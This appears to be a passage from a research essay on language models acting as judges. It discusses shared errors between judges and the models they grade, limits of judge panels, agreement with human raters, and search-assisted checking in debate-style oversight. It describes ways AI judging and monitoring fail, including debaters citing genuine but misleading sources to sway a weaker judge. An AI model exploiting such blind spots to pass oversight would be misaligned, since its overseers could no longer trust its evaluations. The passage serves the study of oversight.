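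They then asked nine judges to mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, with no reference answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had got only 41% right on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B had got 51%. If Qwen2.5-7B did no better in free text than on multiple choice, the judge approved at least half of its wrong answers.

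Among 130 open models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. These models were released by early 2025, so the correlation may not hold for the frontier models of 2026. If it does, replacing a judge with a more capable one from another developer will give a less independent opinion than one might expect.

Shared errors also limit panels of judges. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 30% of claims. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 22%, and adding judges brings this close to zero. But if each is still wrong on 30%, and they all share false beliefs about 20% of claims while their other mistakes are independent, the majority vote is wrong on about 23%, and adding judges can't bring this below 20%.

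*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared a panel of five AI judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer contained hallucinations, the judges agreed with each other about as much as the humans agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.35 against 0.36), but the judges agreed less with the humans (0.24). Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

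Mukherjee and colleagues stress that no panel of these judges, however large, would match a human rater on this question, though the shortfall looks small in their figures. The correlation with the average of two human raters was about 0.29 for a single judge, about 0.41 for a panel of five, an estimated 0.43 for an unlimited panel, and 0.44 for the third rater. Averaging removed much of the noise but left a difference from the human view that the judges shared. The human raters agreed so little among themselves that their view isn't a firm standard of truth.

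Carro and colleagues also tried panels of three to seven judges. Voting weighted by confidence raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining verdicts significantly improved the accuracy of language models. In panels of identical models, a minority that started with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority that started with the wrong one corrected itself. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, so using different models seems to matter more than using many.

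### Does checking with search need less knowledge than answering?

One objection to the argument is that a judge can look up facts it doesn't know. Finding Keller takes a good search and a comparison of two dates, which a model much smaller than ChatGPT's successors can do. In terms of the theorem, search lets a judge make fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates.

In the 2023 FacTool experiment, GPT-4 gave 53 wrong verdicts from memory and 37 with search. The test contained 56 false claims, so accepting every claim would have produced 56 wrong verdicts. By the formula of Dorner and colleagues, GPT-4's verdicts would have saved at most 15% of the human labels from memory and at most 37% with search. The FACTS scores of GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 suggest that search also narrows the gap between small and large models.

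The reply works best where a written source settles the claim and the judge can recognise it. Invented citations are the clearest case. It works less well for claims that something has never happened, for disputed or ambiguous questions, and for knowledge that nobody has written down in one place. A small judge can also misread what it finds, as LLaMA 7B did with Wikipedia passages and Gemma 7B seems to have done with quotations from debaters.

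Search no longer gives the judge better access to facts if the supervised model can search too. GPT-5 missed 22% of the questions on the FACTS search test even with search, and a weaker judge using the same search engine will probably fail on many of those questions too. The judge may still benefit from only having to check one claim instead of writing a whole answer, and from running more searches per claim.

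Dividing the work might help with the rest. The strong model, or an equally strong critic, finds the evidence, a program confirms that each quotation is genuine, and the weaker judge decides whether the evidence supports the claim. This is close to what worked for Khan and colleagues, but in their experiment the story was true by definition. On the web, a debater arguing for Barbara Liskov could quote any of the pages that name her as the first woman with the degree, and the program would verify every quotation. The judge would still have to decide which debater's source is better.
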